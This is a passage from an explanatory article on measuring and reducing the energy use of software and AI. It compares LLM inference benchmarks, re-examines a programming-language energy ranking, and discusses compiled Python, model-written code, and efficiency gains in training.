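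Multiplying a GPU's energy reading by a fixed factor does not reliably estimate the whole machine's energy use. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regression to predict that total from NVML readings, with an average error of 28% to 44%, depending on the model.

### Why figures for Llama 3.1 70B differ six-fold

Even with good instruments, the design of an experiment can change the measured energy use by more than sensor errors do. Elsworth and colleagues cite two published measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. One works out to about 1.72 watt-hours per prompt and the other to about 0.28.

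The higher energy figure comes from Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score*, a public rating scheme that gives models one to five stars. It runs 1,000 queries ten times on H100 GPUs, measures energy with CodeCarbon and scores models only on the GPU's share. It fixes the batch size at one so every model runs under the same conditions.

The lower figure comes from the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, which imitates a busy server. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe how it submits a large set of requests at once to vLLM, serving software that companies use in production. It counts energy only while the batch is at its maximum size, leaving out the start, when the batch is still filling, and the end, when requests run out. Energy per response is then

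*(energy in the busy period ÷ tokens written in the busy period) × average tokens per response*

Both benchmarks count GPU energy only, so the gap does not come from cooling or other equipment. Batch size is the most obvious cause. Larger batches cut energy per token three- to fivefold in the measurements mentioned earlier, which would account for most of the sixfold gap.

Batching is probably not the only cause. A Hugging Face settings file for one AI Energy Score run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, fixes the answer at exactly ten tokens, whereas ML.ENERGY lets models write complete responses. If the 70B run used the same setting, the gap per token is far wider than six-fold. AI Energy Score also lists Llama 3.1 8B at 17.4 watt-hours per 1,000 queries. The 70B model has nine times as many parameters but used about 100 times as much energy. Both ran at batch size one, so batching cannot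 explain that difference. The larger model has to be split across several GPUs, and some of them may have been idle while others worked.

Hugging Face ran the same model on eight older A100 GPUs and reported an even higher figure, 4.91 watt-hours for a 25-token answer, which is nearly 18 times the ML.ENERGY result.

The two benchmarks describe different situations, and neither is wrong. AI Energy Score's figure better represents one person running a model on a private machine, and ML.ENERGY's better represents a popular service at a busy time. Using AI Energy Score's figure for a large service will overestimate the service's footprint. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, concludes that prominent public estimates based on non-production conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

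### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experimenter can attribute a difference in energy use to software only if the task, output quality, hardware, latency limit, load and measurement boundary stay the same.

Comparisons of energy use between models should use the same task, including the length and subject of the prompts. They should also account for quality, because a smaller model that gets more answers wrong is not providing the same service for less energy. Ideally, the measurements should be made on the same physical card, because sensors differ from card to card.

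The latency limit is the longest wait that users will accept. Without a limit, an operator can always save energy by making batches larger. The right limit depends on the use. In a chat, text only has to appear as fast as a person reads, while a programmer may need a whole piece of code before any of it is useful. ML.ENERGY therefore lets its users set a limit and finds the setting that uses the least energy within it.

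Load can even change which model uses less energy. Chung and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3 Small can use less energy than Phi-3 Mini at large batch sizes, despite having nearly twice as many parameters, because it stores less context per request.

The measurement boundary is the list of equipment and activities that a figure includes. Google's figure for the same Gemini prompt is 0.10 watt-hours with a narrow boundary and 0.24 with a broad one. Two figures with different boundaries can't show which software uses less energy.

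### Energy per token and energy per answer

Energy per token is convenient for studying how a chip behaves, but it can be misleading when comparing models that write answers of different lengths. Suppose one model uses 0.10 joules per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while another uses 0.15 joules per token and writes 400. The first uses a third less energy per token, but it uses 100 joules per answer, compared with 60 for the second.

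Such differences are common. Given the same prompts, Mistral Large wrote answers 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8×7B, another model from the same company. ML.ENERGY therefore reports energy per complete response. A benchmark that fixes every answer at ten tokens doesn't measure this difference. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have different token counts in different models.

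### A checklist for claimed savings

1. What is the baseline? It should be the best version already in common use, tuned as carefully as the new one. If a new program uses 10 joules, it saves 90% against a careless version that uses 100, but only 17% against a good existing one that uses 12.
2. Did anyone measure the energy? Estimates from a chip's maximum power rating were up to 4.1 times too high in Chung and colleagues' tests.
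3. Is the saving larger than the instrument's error, and did it recur in repeated runs?
4. Did the runs last several seconds, or repeat short operations for that long?
5. Do both versions do the same task equally well, within the same time limit?
6. Does the load in the test resemble the load where people will use the software?
7. Does the figure cover the whole machine, its idle time and any one-off energy cost, or only the chip while it is busy?

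## Experiments on ordinary programs

### The ranking of 27 languages

The best-known experiment on the energy use of ordinary software compares programming languages. In *Energy Efficiency across Programming Languages* (2017), Pereira and colleagues ran ten small tasks in 27 languages. The tasks came from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a website that collects fast programs for the same tasks in many languages. They include drawing a fractal, simulating orbiting bodies and searching text, and the programs are 22 to 287 lines long. The researchers read the energy use from the processor's RAPL counters and expressed each language's average as a multiple of C's.

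The table shows some of the results, as reproduced in *It's Not Easy Being Green* (van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), which re-examines the ranking. The last column is energy divided by time, which gives average power relative to C.

| Language | Running time | Energy | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rust | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| C++ | 1.56 | 1.34 | 0.86 |
| Java | 1.89 | 1.98 | 1.05 |
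| Go | 2.83 | 3.23 | 1.14 |
| JavaScript | 6.52 | 4.45 | 0.68 |
| TypeScript | 46.20 | 21.50 | 0.47 |
| Python | 71.90 | 75.88 | 1.06 |
| Lua | 82.91 | 45.98 | 0.55 |

Python used 76 times as much energy as C, almost entirely because it took 72 times as long. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions before the program runs. CPython, the standard version of Python, works through the program step by step during the run, checking at every step what kind of value it is handling.

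The ranking became influential outside universities. Speakers from Amazon and Intel cited it in conference keynotes to argue for switching to Rust.

### What the re-examination changed

Some of these results are hard to believe. C++ contains nearly all of C and uses the same compilers, so there is no obvious reason for it to need 34% more energy than C. TypeScript is JavaScript with extra notation and runs on the same software, yet it supposedly needs almost five times as much energy.

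Van Kempen and colleagues re-ran 118 of the original programs in 11 languages, along with 40 larger programs from two standard test suites. They found that differences between the individual programs explained these gaps. The whole gap between C and C++ came from one C++ program, which searched text with a library that made it 8.9 times slower than the C version. The JavaScript program for drawing a fractal used 28 processor cores on average, while the TypeScript one used a single core and took 21 times as long. After minor edits to four programs, all the JavaScript programs also compiled as TypeScript and performed the same.

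Very short runs had also made some languages look worse than they are. Java compiles its most heavily used code while the program runs, so the first run of the fractal program took 2.7 times as long as the average over 15 runs. The original measuring tool also had the RAPL overflow error described earlier, and the published data include some negative energy readings.

To isolate the effect of the language, the researchers restricted each program to one core, fixed the processor at its lowest clock speed and measured again. The power was 189.8 ± 0.5 watts for every language. They conclude that the choice of language has no significant effect on energy use "beyond execution time".

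The choice of language still affects energy use, because it affects how long a program runs. If a Python program takes 70 times as long as a C program on the same single core, it uses about 70 times the energy. The re-examination rules out a separate effect, in which programs in some languages would draw less power than others while running.

The number of active cores does affect power. On the researchers' server, which has 128 logical cores, the processors' power was roughly

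*power in watts = 246 + 31 × log₂(number of active cores)*

One core therefore draws 246 watts and two draw 277, so using a second core saves energy if it makes the program at least 13% faster. All 128 cores draw 463 watts, less than twice as much as one. The memory chips on this machine used only 2% to 8% as much energy as the processors.

### Does energy simply track running time?

On a large server, a program's energy use mostly follows its running time, partly because the server's power draw is constant. RAPL measured the power of two whole processors while only one core was working, so even a large relative difference in that core's power would barely change the total of 190 watts.

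De Medeiros, Nogueira and Quezado (2024), in *Investigating the Energy Consumption of C++ and Java Solutions*, collected programs from CSES, a practice site for programming contests that accepts a program if it gives the right answers within a time limit, usually one second. They chose 15 problems, with at least 30 C++ programs and 30 Java programs for each, and measured the programs' time and energy on desktop computers, subtracting the idle power.

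Among C++ programs for the same problem, energy use was closely related to running time. In 77% of the groups in the main C++ set, the rank correlation between the two was above 0.98, where 1 means that both measures put the programs in the same order. But the power above idle varied between problems. On one desktop, it was about 9.1 watts for a problem about divisors and 12.5 watts for one about finding the largest sum in a list. Running time is therefore a good guide to which of two programs uses less energy when they do the same task, but a poorer one when the tasks differ.

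### Two programs, one language

The contest programs also differ greatly in speed within a single language. De Medeiros and colleagues looked for problems where the fastest program took at least 0.01 seconds on the site's server and the slowest took nearly a second. The slowest could therefore take up to 100 times as long as the fastest, a wider gap than the one between C and Python in the language ranking. These running times were used to select problems and don't measure energy, but the close link between time and energy suggests that energy varied by a similar factor. All of the programs had met the time limit, so the slowest algorithms were excluded.

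One of the problems is to find two numbers in a list of 200,000 that add up to a given total. Checking every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, so a program that did this would probably run out of time. A faster program sorts the list and works inwards from both ends, or stores the numbers so it can look up each number's partner directly.

One program for this problem sorted the list but still used much more energy than others with a similar running time. Its comparison function copied both inputs each time the sorting routine called it, which led to more than six million requests for memory. The researchers kept the same algorithm and language but changed the function to refer to the original values instead of copying them, and both time and energy fell to about a third.

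### Compiling Python

A programmer can also keep the Python code and change the software that runs it. Stoico, Dragomir and Lago (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance and Energy Usage of Compiled Python*, compared eight compilers with CPython on seven programs from the same benchmark collection as the language ranking. They chose single-threaded programs that used no outside libraries, and they ran everything on one core at a fixed clock speed. Over 1,575 runs on a server and a small desktop computer, the two machines gave the same overall pattern. The server's averages were:

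| Tool | Energy, kilojoules | Running time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| CPython | 16.41 | 25.0 |
| Codon | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Numba | 1.33 | 2.2 |
| PyPy | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| Python 3.13's experimental compiler | 12.57 | 19.4 |
| Nuitka | 14.32 | 21.9 |
| Cython | 14.93 | 22.8 |
| Mypyc | 15.09 | 22.7 |
| Pyston-lite | 16.87 | 25.9 |

On average across the programs, Codon saved 95% of the energy, and PyPy and Numba each saved 87%. Dividing energy by time gives 10 to 11 watts for every tool, so the savings again came from the programs finishing sooner.

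Codon and Numba determine the type of each value and produce machine code for that type, which removes most of CPython's checking. PyPy monitors the program as it runs and compiles the parts that repeat. However, Codon accepts only a subset of Python, and the researchers had to add type information to some programs before Codon or Numba would compile them.

Compiling can also increase energy use. On a simulation of orbiting bodies, Codon cut energy use by 99%, but Nuitka, Cython and Mypyc, which translate Python into C or C++, increased it by 48% to 69%. The researchers suspect that the simulation's heavy arithmetic on Python lists translates badly because C has no direct equivalent of those lists.

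Most of the 23% saving attributed to Python 3.13's compiler may come from an ordinary version upgrade rather than from compilation. The researchers compared it with CPython 3.10, and van Kempen and colleagues note that version 3.11 alone was 25% faster than 3.10.

PyPy's result also depends heavily on the choice of programs. In the re-examination of the language ranking, PyPy was about 1.25 times as fast as CPython, a saving of about 20% rather than 87%. Some of those programs used several cores or called outside libraries, and PyPy has less to speed up when compiled code already does the work. Stoico and colleagues also picked programs that ran for at least a minute, which gave PyPy longer to make up for the time spent compiling.

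### Why libraries remove most of the penalty

Most people who do heavy arithmetic in Python call libraries such as NumPy instead of writing out the arithmetic in Python itself. NumPy stores numbers in a compact block and passes the whole block to a compiled routine, so CPython does its checking once per call instead of once per number.

Suppose that an addition takes 0.5 nanoseconds, that CPython adds 50 nanoseconds of overhead to each one, and that each call to the library adds 500 nanoseconds. A million additions take 50.5 milliseconds in plain Python and 0.5 milliseconds in one library call, a hundredfold improvement. Ten additions take 505 nanoseconds either way, so the library helps only if the program gives it large blocks of work.

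Van Kempen and colleagues multiplied two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, a task that suits libraries well. A Python program using the NumPy library was 84 times faster than a simple C++ program and used 44 times less energy, because NumPy had years of optimisation that the C++ program lacked.

Python's standard machine-learning library, scikit-learn, also relies on compiled code. *Who Wins the Race?* (Chattaraj, Chimalakonda and colleagues, 2025) compared it with versions of the same methods written from scratch in Python. The scratch versions used more energy in nearly every test, in one case about ten times as much. It is believable that they used more, but the exact figures are not reliable. For example, one task is listed as using 1,021 joules in 0.019 seconds, which would require an implausible 50 kilowatts or more.

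Any code that stays in plain Python takes as much time and energy as before, so Amdahl's law limits the gain. If a library makes 95% of a program's work 70 times faster, the whole program runs only about 16 times faster.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Matrix multiplication also shows how separate changes combine. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core machine, starting with three nested loops in Python. Every version performs about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

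They reported running times but not energy, so the last column below is a rough estimate of energy from the power formula for van Kempen and colleagues' server, which gives 246 watts for one core and 375 watts for 18.

| Version | Running time, seconds | Speed-up from the previous version | Estimated energy, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | – | 1,746 |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 | 162 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 | 37 |
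| C on all 18 cores | 69.8 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 | 0.40 |
| Vector instructions | 1.10 | 3.5 | 0.11 |
| Hand-written vector code | 0.41 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

Rewriting the program in C instead of Python makes it 47 times faster. Using all 18 cores then makes it another 7.8 times faster but reduces the estimated energy only fivefold, because more cores draw more power.

The largest gain after that comes from changing the order in which the program reads its data. The simple loops read one of the matrices column by column, but C stores it row by row, so neighbouring numbers in a column are 32 kilobytes apart. The processor copies data from main memory into the cache, the small, fast memory on the chip, in pieces of 64 bytes, or eight numbers. The program may use only one of the eight before other data replaces them. Storing that matrix column by column could avoid these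 jumps. The divide-and-conquer version instead splits both matrices into blocks small enough to fit in the cache and finishes with each block before moving on. It does the same arithmetic but reads main memory far less often, and runs 18 times faster.

Changing the multiplication algorithm would save less. Strassen's algorithm, published in 1969, multiplies two matrices using seven half-size multiplications instead of eight. Each time a program applies it, the number of multiplications falls by 12.5%, but additions and memory traffic increase.

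The final version is more than 60,000 times faster than the first, and its estimated energy use is about 40,000 times lower. The true energy saving could be smaller, because vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, can raise a core's power in a way the formula ignores. The NumPy measurement supports the general pattern, though. That version ran 84 times faster and used 44 times less energy, so it drew 1.9 times the power, almost exactly what the formula gives for going from one core to 128.

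A typical programmer could not expect savings as large as either ratio, because anyone who multiplies large matrices in Python probably already uses a library that includes most of these improvements.

### Code written by language models

Language models now write a lot of code, and in early comparisons it was less energy-efficient than code written by people. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (Islam, Jonnala and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 878 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Human reference solutions were 1.17 times as energy-efficient as those from the best model, DeepSeek-v3, and more than twice as efficient as those from Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a few kinds of problem, the models' code used up to 450 times as much energy as the human solutions. A gap that large usually means that the program used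 a worse algorithm.

Results vary with the machine and the language. Apsan, Stoico and colleagues measured 363 Python solutions to nine problems in *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (2025). Human code was more energy-efficient than the language models' code by 16% on a server and 3% on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but the models' code was 25% more efficient on a PC. Code by a specialist in energy-efficient software beat every model on every machine, by at least 17% to 30%. *AI-Powered, But Power-Hungry?* (2025) tested models on hard problems in Python, Java and C++. Their code sometimes beat an efficient human solution, most often in Python.

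Asking a language model for efficient code does not reliably reduce the code's energy use. Apsan and colleagues tried four ways of wording the request, and the best one differed from machine to machine. Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 18 studies and found no wording that worked consistently. The evidence in those studies is uneven, since only two used an external power meter and three did not check that the code was correct before comparing its energy use.

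A more promising approach is to give the model measurements. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) used a system that runs a model's program, records the time and memory each line takes, and sends the results back to the model for another attempt. After five rounds, the code used less energy than the model's first version in 34 of 44 combinations of model and settings. But in 38 of the 44, it still used 6% to 638% more energy than top-rated human solutions.

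The energy figures from this experiment are puzzling. In the case with the 638% excess, the model's programs used 7.4 times as much energy as the human ones but ran about 5% faster. That would require nearly eight times the power, which fits badly with every other experiment in this section, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The running times are probably more reliable. With default settings, they were within 5% of the human programs' times for all 11 models.

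Three of the six combinations that beat human code on energy use solved fewer than 13% of the problems. The other three all used Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the test, which solved about 80%. All the models were open and had 3 to 35 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest commercial systems. The human solutions were also unusually good, since they came from the top-rated entries on a programming forum.

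### Does optimisation by a model repay its energy?

Optimising a program with a model uses energy only once, so the break-even formula given earlier applies. In one setting, Qwen3.5-27B used 6.4 megajoules on the whole set of problems, or about 8,000 joules for each problem it solved. The resulting programs used 0.05 joules less per run than the human solutions, so they would break even after about 160,000 runs. Across the six combinations that saved energy, the median was about 210,000 runs.

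These test programs are so small that even the best code could save little energy per run. The excess of 638% was 1.48 joules per run, so the human solutions used only about 0.23 joules. Even a program that used no energy would have to run more than 30,000 times to recover 8,000 joules.

The starting point matters just as much. *When Faster Isn't Greener* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2025) compared optimised programs with the same model's first attempts instead of human code. According to Emami and colleagues' summary, one very inefficient program went from 318 joules per run to 2.6 and broke even in under 100 runs. At the other extreme, a method that saved 49% per run needed 220,324 runs to break even.

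Larger applications can break even sooner because each run does more work. *SysLLMatic* (2025) presents a system that uses language models to optimise existing software. Assuming 50 runs a day, its changes to BioJava, which analyses protein sequences, saved as much energy within 5 days (250 runs) as the model used to make them. The changes to ZXing, a barcode reader, took 1.6 months, or about 2,400 runs. Both figures depend on the model's assumed energy use, and estimates of that vary widely.

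These break-even figures leave out the energy a human programmer would use to do the same work. A 30-watt laptop uses 108,000 joules in an hour, more than ten times what Qwen3.5-27B used per solved problem. If no good human solution exists yet, the model may use less energy to produce one than a programmer would, provided its code is correct and about as efficient as the programmer's.

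## Experiments on training AI models

People who improve AI training usually report how much computation they saved, but rarely how much electricity. Their standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the computation an old training method needs divided by the computation a new one needs to reach the same performance. Performance usually means the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. If the old method needs 10²² operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs half as many, the gain is 2.

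*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer uses this measure. The team trains a baseline recipe at several sizes and fits a curve of loss against computation. For each proposed change, it uses the curve to estimate how much computation the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. It adopts a change only if the gain is reliable across the sizes and training stays stable.

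### When fewer operations mean less energy

Operations convert into energy through the speed and power of the chips:

*training energy = operations ÷ operations per second × power*

A gain of 2, meaning half as many operations, therefore halves the energy only if the new method runs on the same hardware and keeps it equally busy. Suppose each H100 performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, and draws 700 watts. A run of 1.3 × 10²² operations then takes about 9,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one GPU) and uses 6.3 megawatt-hours. Half the operations at the same speed would use 3.2 megawatt-hours. If the new method suits the chip less well and the speed falls to 250 trillion operations per second, the run uses 5.1 megawatt-hours, a saving of 20% instead of 50%.

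Speed differences of this size do occur. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, compared two model designs trained on the same text. The newer design took 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as the older one at 100 million parameters, but only 1.17 times as many at a billion, so a small test would have overstated the extra time needed at the larger size. Some researchers now check machine time directly. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports an architecture with a gain of about 1.34 at 10²⁰ operations, and the paper's designs also shortened recorded training time.

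Compute-equivalent gain does not capture some savings. FlashAttention cuts time and energy by computing attention with less memory traffic, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of progress in training. The researchers collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula in which each year of progress has the same effect as adding parameters and data. In their preferred version of the formula, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the computation needed.

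Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000, and they warned that some innovations may work only at large scale. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by one of the study's researchers, correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

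Even if the estimate is correct, it doesn't mean that training used less electricity over time, because developers increased the computation they used about a million-fold over the same period. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimate in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* that the energy used to train models rose exponentially over the past decade, even after allowing for more efficient hardware.

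### Testing the changes one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss.

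| Newer choice | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeping numbers in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model tracks word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | A function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | The normalisation formula | 1.09 |
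| Different learning-rate schedules | How fast the parameters change over the run | under 1.05 |

Multiplying gains like these overstates their combined effect. If the separate gains multiplied, going from an LSTM, the leading architecture before the Transformer, to the full modern design would have given a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. This happens because removing one part from a design built around it does more damage than that part's share of the total improvement. Adding up energy savings from separate papers is likely to overstate the total in the same way.

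Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the difference between a 7.9-fold gain and a 22,000-fold gain comes from scale. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can access every earlier token. In their experiments, each tenfold increase in computation cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs. The LSTM therefore falls further behind as the target gets harder. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one.

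The researchers then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and balancing parameters and data better gives another 3.7-fold. The remaining changes give 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms. The first two changes, the ones whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain.

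The experiments are much stronger evidence for the widening gap than for the total. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so training it at the study's 40 tokens per parameter took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues' statistical method gives a very different gain for the same architectural change, 6.6 at 10²² operations, with a range of 3.2 to 28.2.

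If the gains do depend on scale, small projects have saved much less energy than the headline figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ operations is perhaps 20-fold. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. No developer today would train a large LSTM, so most of the 3,360-fold gain is a saving that developers have already made.

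### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the training text, which may explain part of what is missing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on the same ten sets of fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while the same change in recipe gave 3.7. The later collections are larger and more carefully filtered, for instance by a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model.

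Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold gain over six years, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold. The component tests showed the same shortfall. The result also depends on the test questions. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers and computer code, did worse than the simple 2019 collection, probably because the test consisted mostly of general questions in everyday English. Careful filtering may help large models less, since they can absorb more mediocre text.

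### Balancing parameters and data

A developer with a fixed budget of computation can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

*C = 6 × N × D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Later researchers traced the difference partly to the small size of Kaplan's models and to the way he counted parameters.

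Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula for the loss:

*loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28*

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. If one term is much larger than the other, the developer has spent the budget badly. Putting the two rules into the formula for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives:

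| Plan | Parameters, billions | Tokens, billions | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 | 43 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla, same budget | 5.8 | 373 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.12 |
| Chinchilla, same loss as Kaplan | 3.2 | 183 | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 2.22 |

The Kaplan plan has a data penalty of 0.43 and a parameter penalty of only 0.09. A model about 15 times smaller, trained on more data, reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less computation. Because the code and hardware can stay the same, training energy should fall by about as much. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar gain, of 2 to 4 times. The smaller model also needs much less energy for each answer. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

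### Training a small model for longer

The Chinchilla rule minimises the energy of training and ignores the energy of use. A developer who expects many users can choose a smaller model than the rule suggests and make up for it with more text. According to the same formula, all four of these models would reach a loss of 2.12:

| Parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
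| 5.8 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 2.9 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 101 |

Halving the model's size requires only 21% more computation. Halving it again requires a much larger increase, and the model in the last row is impractical to train because the penalty for having few parameters leaves almost none of the allowance for the data penalty. The exact figures for the smallest models are unreliable because they lie far outside the data used to fit the formula.

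Suppose the best-balanced run uses 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and the finished model uses 0.2 watt-hours per query. Training a half-size model instead takes about 1 GWh more. If energy per query also falls by half, each query saves 0.1 watt-hours, and 10 billion queries save as much energy as the extra training used. Halving the size again takes another 8.4 GWh and saves only another 0.05 watt-hours per query, so it takes about 170 billion queries to make up the difference. A service that answers 2.5 billion queries a day would reach that number in about ten weeks, while one that answers ten million a day would take 46 years.

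On a busy server, a half-size model saves less than half the energy. In the earlier example at batch size 64, it saved 33%, which would raise the figure of 10 billion queries to about 15 billion.

Meta's Llama models are a rough real-world example. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) lists training emissions of 62 tonnes for Llama 2 13B and 420 tonnes for Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller but was trained on about seven times as much text. The paper also reports tests of both models on an H100 GPU. When 2,400 requests arrived at once, the older model caused 11.3 grams of emissions and the newer one 3.7. At that rate, the newer model's savings offset its extra training emissions after about 110 billion requests. The comparison understates the benefit of the extra training because the newer model is also better, but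 that model also has design changes that reduce energy use regardless of size.

Patel and Han say that leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard, to save computation later.

### Mixture of experts and fewer bits

A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic during training as well as in use. Gundlach and colleagues put its compute-equivalent gain at about 2 at most, based on earlier comparisons. The saving in machine time can be much smaller, because the chips also have to send each token to the right experts. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as single-expert models of matched size. If a 32-expert model needed half the operations but took 1.69 times as long per operation, it would save about 15% of the GPU-hours.

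Those were small models, with up to 590 million parameters, and larger ones can have less overhead. Morrison, Na and colleagues report the energy used to train several of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. One is a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Training it took 10.8 megawatt-hours per trillion tokens, compared with 10 for an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model and 39 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter one. The additional parameters added only about 8% to the energy per token. How much energy this saves overall depends on how close the model comes in quality to the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

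Low-precision training reduces the energy of each operation rather than the number of operations. With 8 bits per number instead of 16, the chip moves half as many bytes and can do roughly twice as many multiplications per second. However, rounding errors can build up and spoil the model. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) describes a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on a trillion tokens using an 8-bit format. Its final loss was within 0.1% of the loss with 16 bits.

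That result shows that quality is preserved, but not how much energy is saved. If matrix multiplications take up 70% of the running time and 8-bit numbers double their speed, the run gets 35% shorter, and energy use falls by about the same percentage if power stays constant. Converting between formats reduces the saving. Researchers are now testing 4-bit numbers. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the trillion that NVIDIA used in its own 4-bit test. Shorter runs are weaker evidence because training can become unstable late in a run.

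### Tuning the batch size and the power limit

Developers can also save energy without changing the model, by adjusting the batch size and the chip's power limit during training. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update to its parameters. Large batches keep the chip busy, but beyond a certain size the model needs more passes through the data to reach the same accuracy. The power limit caps how much electricity the chip may draw. The last few watts add little speed, so a lower limit can save energy even though the run takes longer.

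You, Chung and Chowdhury (2022) built *Zeus*, a system that searches for the best combination of power limit and batch size. (The measurement library of the same name grew out of this work.) Zeus tries each power limit for a few seconds at the start of a run, and different batch sizes on successive runs of the same job. On six models for tasks such as speech recognition and image classification, it cut the energy needed to reach a fixed accuracy by 15.3% to 75.8%. Training time fell by up to 60.1% for some models and rose by up to 12.8% for others.

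The largest savings are probably due in large part to inefficient baseline settings. The baseline used the maximum power limit and the batch size from the original publication or, if there wasn't one, the largest that reliably reached the target. For the speech model, this was a batch size of 192 and a limit of 250 watts, but training used the least energy with a batch size of 32 and a limit of 100 watts. Changing only the power limit saved 3.0% to 31.5%. The models were also small, and the method tries out batch sizes by running the same job repeatedly, which a company that trains a huge model only once can't do.

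### Slowing chips that would otherwise wait

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers often divide the layers into stages on different GPUs and pass the data from one stage to the next. The stages rarely take exactly the same time. A GPU with less work finishes early and waits for the others, so it ran faster than it needed to.

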